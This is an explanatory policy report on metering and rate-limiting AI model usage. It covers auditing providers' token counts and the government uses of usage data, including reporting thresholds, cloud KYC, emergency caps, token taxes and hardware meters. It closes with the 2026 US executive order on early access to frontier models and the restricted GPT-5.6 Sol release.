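The highest tier's limit is now 8 times the lowest tier's for Fable and 5 times for Opus. A customer in the lowest standard tier can send Opus 5.5 about 67 times as much text a minute as the smallest allowance in May permitted. If the old limits hindered misuse, the new ones hinder it much less. Nothing suggests that Anthropic raised the limits because of a judgement about safety. It says they are meant to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and protect customers from overspending, and a provider with more computing capacity has a commercial reason to loosen them.

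In practice, the monthly spending cap is often a tighter limit than the per-minute limit. Suppose, for simplicity, that input costs $1 per million tokens. A customer in the lowest tier who ran Opus 5.5 at full speed would reach the $500 cap after 250 minutes, and Anthropic would then refuse further requests until the next month unless the customer obtained a higher limit. Even the highest tier's $200,000 cap would last only about two weeks at full speed. Because the spending cap limits total use rather than speed, it is the stronger control on harms that build up over days, although companies rarely describe it as a safety measure.

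### Tokens are not computation

Laws that refer to the size of a model's training run measure it in operations. The tokens a model processes in use can be converted to operations only roughly. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for that token). The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight.

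A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. To reach 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in a US executive order that the government has since revoked, it would have to process

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens

A customer at the top of Anthropic's standard range, using 14.4 billion tokens a day, would need about 95 years to reach a compute threshold designed for training runs. If the model had 10 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion, each token would take a tenth of the computation and the customer would need about 950 years, so such a threshold would never catch an individual customer.

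The conversion is also rough. It leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It overstates the computation needed for cached tokens, because the model has already done most of the work on them. Different models cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Outsiders often can't do the calculation, because developers of closed models seldom publish N.

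Even an exact count of operations would be a poor measure of danger, because computation is as weak an indicator of capability when a model is used as when it is trained. Ansari expects any threshold that identifies dangerous use by the amount of computation to stop working as models become more efficient. A token count is only meaningful alongside the model's name, and the usage record contains both.

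### Which harms need volume?

A usage limit can stop somebody from doing a great deal of something. Whether this helps depends on how much output the harm requires.

An automated influence campaign that needs a million different messages of 200 tokens each would use 200 million output tokens. At 8,000 output tokens a minute, the lowest limit that Ansari recorded in May, one account would have taken more than 17 days to write them. At 400,000 a minute, the limit for Opus 5.5 in today's lowest standard tier, it would take a little over eight hours. If output cost $10 per million tokens, the messages would cost $2,000, so the $500 spending cap would stop the campaign a quarter of the way through. Copying a model by distillation and sending personalised fraud to thousands of people also take a large volume of output.

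A limit slows such projects down, which gives the provider time to notice them. It also raises their cost, because the operator has to pay for a higher tier or run several accounts. If a thief uses a key stolen from an honest customer, the limit caps the damage. The provider doesn't need to understand what the messages are for to get any of these benefits.

No rate limit that leaves the service usable could stop a person from getting one dangerous answer, such as working code to exploit a published software flaw or a missing step in making a toxin. An answer of 1,000 tokens uses 0.25% of one minute's output allowance in that same tier, and would have used 12.5% under the old limit of 8,000. A provider has to prevent this harm by refusing the request, screening the output or controlling who may ask.

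Many serious cases lie between the two. An agent looking for an unknown flaw in a program may read the code for hours and try thousands of approaches before writing a short exploit. A usage limit can interrupt that search. It can also interrupt repeated attempts at a hard problem, which can let a weaker model do the work of a stronger one. In these cases a tight budget reduces what the user can get out of the model, as well as how often. But more efficient models will need less usage to do the same work, so a provider would have to keep lowering the limit for each new model. Anthropic's standard limits have instead risen since May.

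Honest customers, such as a hospital summarising its old records or a company translating its whole catalogue, may use more tokens than the influence campaign. A limit low enough to stop the campaign outright would also stop these customers, unless the provider could tell them apart through vetting or a track record.

### What a provider can learn without reading anything

Metering works on counts, so a provider can still meter usage when it has promised not to keep the text. It still has to count the tokens of a customer with a zero-retention agreement in order to bill them.

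The counts can be quite detailed. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* lets an organisation's administrators retrieve its usage by minute, hour or day. In the June 2026 version, they could separate new input, cached input and output, and sort the figures by API key, workspace, model, service tier, context length and region. Anthropic presumably sees at least as much about every customer.

An analyst could infer a fair amount from such figures. Traffic that rises at nine and falls at five probably comes from people at work, while traffic that stays level through the night probably comes from software. Long inputs with very short outputs suggest sorting or checking documents, and short inputs with long outputs suggest writing. If an API key is inactive for months and then suddenly runs at full speed, someone may be using it without authorization.

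These are all guesses about the kind of activity and don't reveal its purpose. The night-time line could be an influence campaign, or an agent repairing software while its owner sleeps, a use AI companies advertise. So an unusual pattern is a reason to look further. The provider can then read some of the text if it has kept it, or ask the customer if it hasn't.

The counts also have gaps. A business that builds a chatbot on Claude may send the requests of many thousands of people through one key, and Anthropic's figures then show one large customer. Requests from Anthropic's own test page have no key attached. Limits on requests and tokens may miss other kinds of consumption, which is partly why OpenAI, according to Ansari, also limits images and minutes of audio.

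One proposal would let providers learn more about how customers use a model without storing any text. Some large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token activates only some parts of the network. A provider could log which parts a request activates and infer whether the customer is writing code, recalling facts or doing long reasoning. Ansari reports that none of the providers in the study offers such logs. They would also weaken the claim that a meter doesn't look at content, since their purpose would be to learn what the content is like.

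### How ready are the tools?

The activation log is one of twenty mechanisms in Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy of tools that authorities could use to govern AI at the point of inference. Ansari began with 27 candidates. Each had to differ in practice from the others and have at least one academic source explaining how it would work and at least one piece of evidence from a provider, either a product feature or a documented gap. Ansari dropped two candidates for lack of provider evidence and merged five into related entries.

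The evidence comes from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, mostly as it stood on 22 May 2026. Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale and chose the more cautious rating when in doubt.

| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Token accounting; rate limits; account identification |
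| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling | 2 | Proof from trusted hardware of what ran; activation logs |
| Requires R&D | Key components are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proofs of inference; a certificate for each output |
| Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

Metering has three parts, all in the top row: counting tokens per request, counting cached and reasoning tokens separately, and limiting rates. The four providers already offer all three, so a government that required such records could expect companies to comply fairly soon.

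"Currently deployable" means only that companies sell the technology, and Ansari says explicitly that the label doesn't certify a complete system of oversight. By this definition, an electricity company with a meter in every home has deployable metering even if nobody inspects the meters. In a separate analysis of adversaries, Ansari finds that the ratings hold mainly for cooperative providers and for users of modest ability.

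The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater, an engineer from outside the field, assessed seven of the twenty mechanisms without seeing Ansari's scores. The two agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Ansari reports a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.74. Without the weighting it is 0.53, and changing one rating would shift the weighted figure by about 0.13. Ansari also searched the providers' documentation by keyword and did not read it all, and the Amazon evidence came from a single manual of some 4,800 pages.

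This matters little for metering. Both raters put rate limits and reasoning-token accounting in the top category. The second rater didn't score basic token accounting, which was the worked example in the instructions, but anyone can confirm that it exists by looking at a bill. There is more uncertainty about the tools that would show whether the bill is correct.

### Checking the provider's meter

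A customer can count the words in an answer but not the hidden reasoning behind it. Researchers have mostly studied this as a consumer problem, because a provider that charges by the token gains from overstating the count. Under a government limit or reporting duty, a provider might instead understate a valuable customer's use, so metering has to be protected against both overstatement and understatement.

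*CoIn* (2025) proposes that a third party audit the provider's token counts. The provider converts its hidden tokens into numerical fingerprints and commits to them in a hash tree, a structure that reveals later changes. The auditor then checks the number of tokens and whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. In tests, this detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. But *Token Inflation* (2026) found that a provider could inflate counts by an average of 1,469% without detection. The auditor judges whether the reasoning looks right, so a dishonest provider can pass by reusing or inventing plausible reasoning.

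Signed records are harder to alter unnoticed, because a digital signature shows who issued a record and whether it has changed since. A provider that signs every usage record when issuing it can't quietly rewrite last month's totals, but it can still sign a false number. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) makes the same point about cryptographic commitments in general, which support a later audit but don't prove that the provider ran the model faithfully. Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' reasoning or tool calls, and Ansari rates this kind of signing as deployable. The second rater called it near-term, because no provider yet signs the full chain of an agent's work in a form that outsiders can check.

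Trusted hardware goes further by letting an outsider check that the provider used the approved counter. The counter runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor that the machine's owner can't easily tamper with. The processor issues a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program running there. Chips and cloud services with this feature are on sale, but none of the four providers offers it through its ordinary model interface. Ansari attributes this more to product decisions than to missing technology, and rates the approach as near-term.

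The most demanding option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider verify that a particular model produced an output without seeing the model's weights. Any realistic scheme must protect the model's secrecy. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing such services, requires that the model's design, weights and internal states stay confidential. Zero-knowledge proofs meet this condition but require far too much computation for frontier models, so Ansari places them in the research category.

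*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a prototype that combines several of these ideas. It is designed for an agent that makes many model calls through a broker, a company that chooses among providers. The user signs a policy that limits calls, tokens and spending. Each time a call passes from the agent's software to the broker, or from the broker to the provider, both sides sign the handover. An auditor later matches every call that a provider accepted to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. This catches a broker that charges twice for one call and leaves out another, which checking each receipt separately would miss.

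The prototype added little overhead. On five models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, it handled 94% to 107% as many requests as an unprotected service, with the figures above 100% presumably reflecting noise on shared machines. It added 54 to 66 milliseconds of online processing per request. It also rejected all 1,600 attempts to pass off a false bill with valid signatures. A plain signed log accepted the first attempt in each of 100 trials, but a log that also cross-checked the handovers did as well as TokenProv, so the protection against these attacks came from the cross-checking.

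The experiments did not fully test the hardest parts. The mathematical proofs covered the bill's arithmetic and its link to the request, but not whether the model had run as claimed. The hardware test protected only the key that signed the receipts. The counting took place on an ordinary processor, so a signed receipt would have passed even if the count was wrong. The models were also much smaller than frontier ones.

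Du and colleagues also tested collusion between the parties. When the broker and the provider colluded, the auditor caught them in all 500 trials, because the agent's software had kept its own signed copy of a handover. When the agent's software and the broker hid a call together, or all three parties agreed on the same false history, the audit passed in all 500 trials. The audit may still be enough for a customer who fears overcharging, since the customer is unlikely to help falsify the bill. But a government that wants to know how much a company's favoured client has used cannot rely on it, because the client and the company may both prefer a smaller number. The government would need evidence that neither of them controls, such as readings from the data centre's power supply, but measuring the energy of individual requests is the one mechanism that Ansari rates as speculative.

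## What could governments do with usage data and limits?

Model hosts and cloud companies already collect most of the usage data a government might want, but governments have used little of it so far. Researchers and legislators have proposed five main uses:

| Use | What someone counts | Who counts | What triggers action | What follows | Has any government adopted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
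| Reports on very large users | Tokens or operations per customer | Model host | Use above a set amount | A report to a regulator, which can ask questions | None known for use; the US revoked its rule for training |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Chip-hours, converted to operations | Cloud provider | A customer nears the threshold | Checks, then approval, a report or a refusal | In part: a condition on some US chip exports since January 2026 |
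| Emergency caps | Tokens or chip-hours per period | Model host or cloud provider | An official declares an emergency | Slower or suspended service | None known |
| Taxes on usage | The number or value of tokens | Model host, perhaps with a cloud provider as auditor | A sale | Payment | Proposals only |
| Checks on an international agreement | Operations, chip-hours or electricity | Data centres, chips or inspectors | A total above the agreed limit | An inspection or a formal complaint | None known |

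### Reports on very large users

A government could require hosts to report every customer whose use passes a set amount. Ansari compared the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that all count training computation and none creates a duty tied to inference.

A regulator could not reuse the training thresholds for usage, since even the largest standard customers would take decades to reach them. A usage threshold would have to be much lower and specific to each model. The customers above it would mostly be well-known companies with a lot of text to process, but a government could still use the list to see which firms run very large numbers of agents and to notice when an unfamiliar name appears.

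People who want to stay off the list can split their use. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and customers have spread their money over several days or accounts to avoid this, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expect AI developers to try the same with computing power. A single company can look for accounts that seem to belong to the same customer. Companies would have to share data to find a customer who has split the work among competitors, and US antitrust law may restrict that.

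### Screening a million customers

A rule that requires hosts to report customers above a volume threshold will probably also need to cover customers whose activity looks suspicious, but most of those reports could be about honest customers. Suppose 100 of a host's one million customers misuse its model, and the host has a test that catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. The test gives the right answer for 99% of customers, but it flags 90 misusers and 9,999 honest customers, so only about one flag in 112 is correct. Honest customers outnumber misusers by 9,999 to one, so even a 1% error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

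In general, the share of flags that are correct is

sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of customers who are misusers, s is the share of misusers the test catches, and f is the share of honest customers it flags. The table shows what happens when the host changes one thing at a time.

| Method | Misusers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original test | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
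| A test that catches every misuser | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| A test that wrongly flags only 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The original test, then a second, independent one that is equally accurate | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| The original test, used only on 10,000 customers who include 80 of the misusers | 72 | 99 | 42% |

Flagging fewer honest customers improves a list of flagged accounts far more than catching additional misusers does. A host could reduce these false flags by using signals more closely tied to harm than usage volume, such as repeated attempts to get around a cyber safeguard from an account opened with a stolen card.

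A second check helps most, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the first test looks for heavy traffic at night and the second for heavy traffic at weekends, the same legitimate software will set off both, and most of the 9,999 will stay on the list. Reading some of the text or asking the customer for an explanation is a more independent check. The last row shows the effect of access tiers. If most misusers have to apply for a risky capability, the host can screen only the applicants, but it will miss the 20 misusers who did not apply.

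These numbers also matter for deciding how to respond to a flag. If the host suspended every flagged account, it would cut off 111 honest customers for each misuser. If an analyst spent two hours on each flag instead, one round of screening would take about 20,000 hours, or ten people working for a year. A law that made hosts forward every flag would move this work to the government without reducing it. The 90% detection rate would probably fall over time, because misusers would learn which signals to avoid.

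### What bank reporting has cost

Banks have more than fifty years of experience with such reports. US law requires them to identify their customers and the people who own those customers, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury. Egan and Heim cite an estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The federal budget for 2024 gave FinCEN $229 million. On these figures, US institutions spent nearly $180 on compliance for every dollar the government budgeted for FinCEN.

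Regulators did not enforce the money-laundering reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply across the industry, and customers became more evasive. Penalties got banks to file reports, but neither the number of reports nor the money spent on them shows how much money laundering the system prevented. A government that copied this system for AI would need to decide in advance how to measure success, such as by confirmed cases of misuse per thousand reports.

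Egan and Heim expect reporting on computing power to be much less burdensome than reporting in banking, because it would cover only the handful of customers who train frontier models, and the companies that serve them are large. This is a good argument for their proposal, but it does not apply to everyday use of a model. Popular hosted models have millions of users, so reporting on them would be much more like reporting in banking.

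### Identity checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers rent out computing power, which customers can use to train or run models of their own. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make these providers carry out know-your-customer checks on anyone who rents enough to train a frontier model. Providers bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), and they can convert this into operations:

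operations = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

If a customer runs a chip at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then needs about 69 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. The provider knows the chip-hours exactly but has to estimate what percentage of the peak the customer achieves. If the customer actually achieves 20%, the same rental yields half as many operations.

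As a customer approaches the threshold, the provider would ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would also ask in general terms what the computing power is for. The provider would compare the answers with the government's high-risk profiles, which might include being on a sanctions list, having unclear funding, or requesting far more computing power than today's best models need. It would report any match, and export rules could require it to refuse the customer. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing power used for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, and reviewing it regularly.

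They prefer this to a ban on renting chips to Chinese customers, which they think would push those customers towards other suppliers. It is also more flexible than a control on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip after export.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud providers secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers report, and enforce rules. They judged that providers could already use billing information and technical data on hardware use to count the operations in a large workload and probably tell training from inference. Providers could not check which data a customer trained on without looking at the customer's code or data. The scheme also has to cover companies that own their data centres, since a developer could otherwise avoid it by treating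 its computing as internal.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have adopted part of this for US cloud companies and their foreign resellers. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that the companies and resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs. Commerce could have exempted some companies and restricted customers from certain countries. The rule left out domestic customers, whom Heim and colleagues wanted to include when they used frontier-scale computing. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025.

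Later efforts have used export controls to address the same gap. In January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), Commerce did not treat cloud computing as an export, so a company that could not buy a controlled chip might still rent one. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 that month for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licences for remote use and punish violations. The Senate has its own version, but a think tank brief, IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, argues that it defines cloud services too narrowly.

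Commerce did adopt one narrower requirement, also in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the department reviews applications to export certain chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an applicant must describe the checks the buyer will use to keep military and other barred users from reaching the chips remotely, and must name the intended remote customers in listed countries, including China, Belarus and Cuba. The identity check is a condition of the sale and does not apply to a cloud company that rents out chips it already has in the United States.

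### Emergency caps

An emergency cap would temporarily reduce how much customers can use a model. A government might want one if somebody published a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards, or if attackers were using a model in an ongoing campaign. The law would have to specify who can declare the emergency, which models the cap covers and when it ends.

The technology to limit usage is mostly available. Providers already enforce rate limits, and Ansari found that two of the three providers the study examined most closely have features for suspending a running deployment. Heim and colleagues write that a cloud provider could slow a customer down, reduce its computing power or stop a workload while the authorities investigate. But a cloud provider can't reliably single out one model without seeing the customer's code or data. The model's host can, so the host would have to apply any cap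 on a particular model.

Suppose a government ordered a tenfold cut in the output limit for Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's lowest standard tier. Leaving the spending cap aside, the influence campaign of a million messages would take about 83 hours instead of eight. An operator with ten accounts could still finish in eight hours, so a cap depends on good identity checks. The cap would slow honest customers just as much. In a cyber emergency, the security teams repairing the damage might need more capacity than usual, so a cap that applied to everyone could make things worse. Exempting defenders would help if the host had vetted them before the emergency.

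Some researchers want a cap on computing power as part of a general power to halt AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers refuse computing power above a set level to anyone the authorities have not verified and approved. The authorities could then pause frontier training by withholding approval. This would stop new models more readily than it would limit the use of existing ones, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

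The nearest precedent is Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of US export controls. All customers lost access to both models, rather than having their usage capped. A cap would have let honest users keep some service, but it would not have addressed any objection to what the models could do in a single answer.

### Taxes on usage

Most supporters of a usage tax want to replace the revenue that governments will lose if AI takes over paid work. Safety is rarely their aim, but the proposals are still relevant to metering because a tax authority needs audited counts of AI usage, and a regulator could use the same counts for other purposes.

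The most detailed US proposal is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would pay the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed and 3% of its income from AI services and certain deals with related companies. Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5% and rise as unemployment goes above that level. The revenue would fund public jobs. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the official record, shows that the House referred the bill to two committees.

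The token formula would apply less often than the bill's reputation as a token tax suggests. It produces the larger amount only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI income. A company that sells $1 billion of tokens at market prices and has no other AI income would owe $30 million, because the income formula gives $30 million and the token formula gives $20 million. The token formula matters mainly for companies that give away a lot of usage or sell it well below the market price.

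Other proposals would tax usage by the number of tokens. The investor Mark Cuban suggested less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reported in May 2026. At 50 cents, the tax on the influence campaign above would be $100, far too little to deter anyone willing to pay for the messages. A flat charge per token would also raise the price of cheap models by the largest percentage. At the same rate, it would add 5% to a price of $10 per million tokens and double a price of 50 cents.

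Critics doubt that tokens are a sound basis for a tax. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks how anyone would identify one token when software can divide and rearrange tokens in countless ways. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, support a token tax but agree that tokens are not a standard unit, since counts vary with the language and the model. They would therefore charge a percentage of the bill and set separate rates for different model families.

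Under the proposed token tax, the cloud provider would act as an intermediary between the AI company and the tax office. The provider would first try to verify the token count from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use, and if that failed too, it would carry out an audit with access to the model's internal workings. The tax would be collected where people use the model, so that countries without AI companies also receive revenue. The National (2026) reports that the Institute for Public Policy Research in Britain has proposed an international version.

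Irwin and colleagues would exempt from the tax business customers who use AI to produce something else. The economists Korinek and Lockwood likewise argue for separating final services from productive investment. Such an exemption would avoid taxing the same work at several stages, but it would leave a large part of AI use untaxed and require the tax office to know what each customer does with its tokens.

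Models that companies run themselves are harder to tax because no outside host counts their usage. Cuban would exempt open-source models and use on personal devices. The House bill would tax a company that deploys an open-weight model "to reduce workforce costs" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). A tax inspector would then have to establish why the company deployed the model as well as how much it used it.

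### Meters in chips and data centres

A meter at a model's interface counts only requests to one company's model, while a meter in the hardware could measure the chips' work whichever model was running. The hardware meter would cover downloaded models, copied models and a developer's internal use, none of which passes through a customer interface.

Governments could measure computing use at the chip, the data centre or the electricity supply. A counter inside a chip could add up the chip's operations or hours of activity, sign the total with a key stored in the chip, and send it to a regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes automatic reports of this kind for large-scale use. A data centre could instead record which chips were busy and for how long, as cloud companies do for billing. Electricity meters are the crudest option, and governments have begun to collect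 their readings for environmental reasons. Heim and colleagues cite an EU rule that requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for a few hundred advanced AI chips, to report their energy use.

A hardware meter covers more than an interface meter but reveals less about each use. By the usual rule of thumb for converting operations to tokens, the chip-hour in the earlier example could produce up to 7 million tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters, or 70 million from one with 10 billion. The counter would show the same total for both, and for a weather forecast that used the same number of operations. An analyst can look at how the operator has connected the chips to help distinguish large training runs from inference, but this won't show whether the work is harmful. The hardware total is most useful as a check on other records. If a company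 reports little use of its models while its chips run at full capacity, a regulator has a reason to ask what the chips are doing.

### Verifying an international agreement

Two governments might agree to limit how much computing power goes into AI, or to pause large training runs. Each would want evidence that the other was complying. Company records would not be enough, because a government that wanted to cheat could order its companies to falsify them. Ansari found no inference-stage mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Each government would therefore need measurements that the other could not alter.

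Hardware meters are the better starting point for this, since an agreement about total computing power doesn't depend on which model is running. Inspectors would need a list of each country's chips, seals or signatures that reveal tampering, and visits to confirm that the listed chips are where they should be. They could also compare the chips' metered totals with the data centre's electricity use. Of these checks, only the electricity comparison might reveal a chip that was never listed. Inspectors would almost certainly notice 100,000 unlisted chips on one site, but several hundred in an ordinary office building would be much harder to find.

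Finance offers a less intrusive model. The Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of Seven founded in 1989, sets 40 recommendations that member countries write into their own laws. It also publishes a list of countries with inadequate safeguards and calls on members to apply stricter checks to businesses from those countries. In August 2023 the list was North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Egan and Heim also point to the Egmont Group, through which 166 national financial intelligence units share information. An AI version could check whether each country's metering rules work without giving foreign inspectors access to every data centre. That might be enough to stop companies from moving to the country with the weakest rules, but it would be much weaker evidence that a rival government was not running a secret project.

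## How does the US government take part in choosing who gets access?

Governments have made little use of metering, but in June 2026 the US government began helping to decide access tiers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites AI developers to show their most capable models to the government first and to work with officials to choose the first outside users. Officials have since asked for restrictions that go beyond the text of the order, though most of the evidence about these restrictions comes from press reports.

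The order followed Anthropic's warning in April about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests the order was a compromise between officials who worried about cyberattacks and others who shared the technology industry's fear that regulation would hold American companies back.

### The text of the order

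Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the rules on access. It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

One task under the order was to develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, the order would not cover a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking.

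The other job was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on conditions that protect confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to select "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early. The stated aim of early access is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure".

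Under its final clause, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause stops officials from using section 3 to license models, but it doesn't forbid them to ask a company for a delay. Section 5 also preserves agencies' powers under other laws, such as export control law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

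Like the OpenAI framework that Kembery and Reed criticised in 2024, Trump's order doesn't define whom to trust. It contains no criteria for trusted partners, no application or appeal procedure, and no legally enforceable rights. Section 2 does direct CISA to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and it gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. A small hospital might therefore get such a model through CISA or as a trusted partner, but its managers couldn't tell from the order where to apply.

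The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, lists further weaknesses. The review has gaps if major developers stay out of it, and it may miss risks if the threshold is too narrow or the review too short. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details of many companies' models in one place, where attackers might look for them. The government is also a customer for these models. The explainer describes a memorandum, which Trump signed three days after the order, directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

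### From a new model to public release

The order covers only part of the path that a model now takes:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer asks the government whether its model is covered | The order |
| 2. The NSA director decides, using the classified threshold | The order |
| 3. The government gets access for up to 30 days | The order |
| 4. The developer and the government select trusted partners | The order makes this a joint choice; press reports in July described government approval of partners |
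| 5. Trusted partners use the model before the public does | The order, which sets no time limit |
| 6. The government agrees to a general release | Press reports only; the White House denies that it gives approvals |
| 7. The developer releases the model to the public | No procedure in the order |

The 30 days in the text run up to the date on which the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though many accounts describe them as a review before public release. The legal journal Just Security points out that the government and a developer could therefore keep a model within a circle of partners indefinitely and never release it broadly. It is also unclear whether the government has to give up its own access when the 30 days are over.

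### The restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol

The first restricted release after the order happened before the framework was ready. OpenAI had planned to open its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave only roughly 20 customers access, and did not name them.

Accounts differ on who chose these customers. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), only customers the administration had approved could use Sol. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, used weaker language, describing them as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Officials could have received a list of customers without having the power to reject any, and neither account shows whether they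 rejected anyone.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his post about the change with "Bad news". The company said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". However, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary.

OpenAI gave uncertainty about Sol's risks as one reason for releasing it in phases. It judged that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold, but acknowledged that it could pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools. In his post, however, Altman attributes the limited preview to the government alone.

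The restriction lasted 13 days. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. GPT-5.6 reached the public the next day, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that month.

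### Gold Eagle

In mid-July, the administration launched Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the order had called for by 2 July. Its formal role is technical. The Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other agencies coordinate with AI companies and infrastructure operators to search software for flaws, confirm those they find, decide which to repair first and distribute the patches. This part of the order gives the clearinghouse no say over who may use a model.

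On 17 July, CNBC reported a much larger government role in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was now deciding which companies and other organizations could use the latest frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this themselves, through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. One anonymous source said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving companies. CNBC also reported, citing one person, that future releases would need explicit government approval of the partners.

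A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. Any testing or meetings were "voluntary", the official said, and "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The denial may not contradict CNBC's report. CNBC's sources were describing the choice of early partners, in which the order gives the government a role anyway. The two sides could both be right if the "scope" of a release means only how widely a company eventually sells a model, but not if it includes the choice of early partners. CNBC's evidence is also thin, since it comes from a few anonymous sources. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) stated the claim as fact the next day, but it relied on CNBC's sources and so adds no separate confirmation.

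### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. The White House would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Observers had expected the details to be public, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

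Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use in the tests or how it would report the results.

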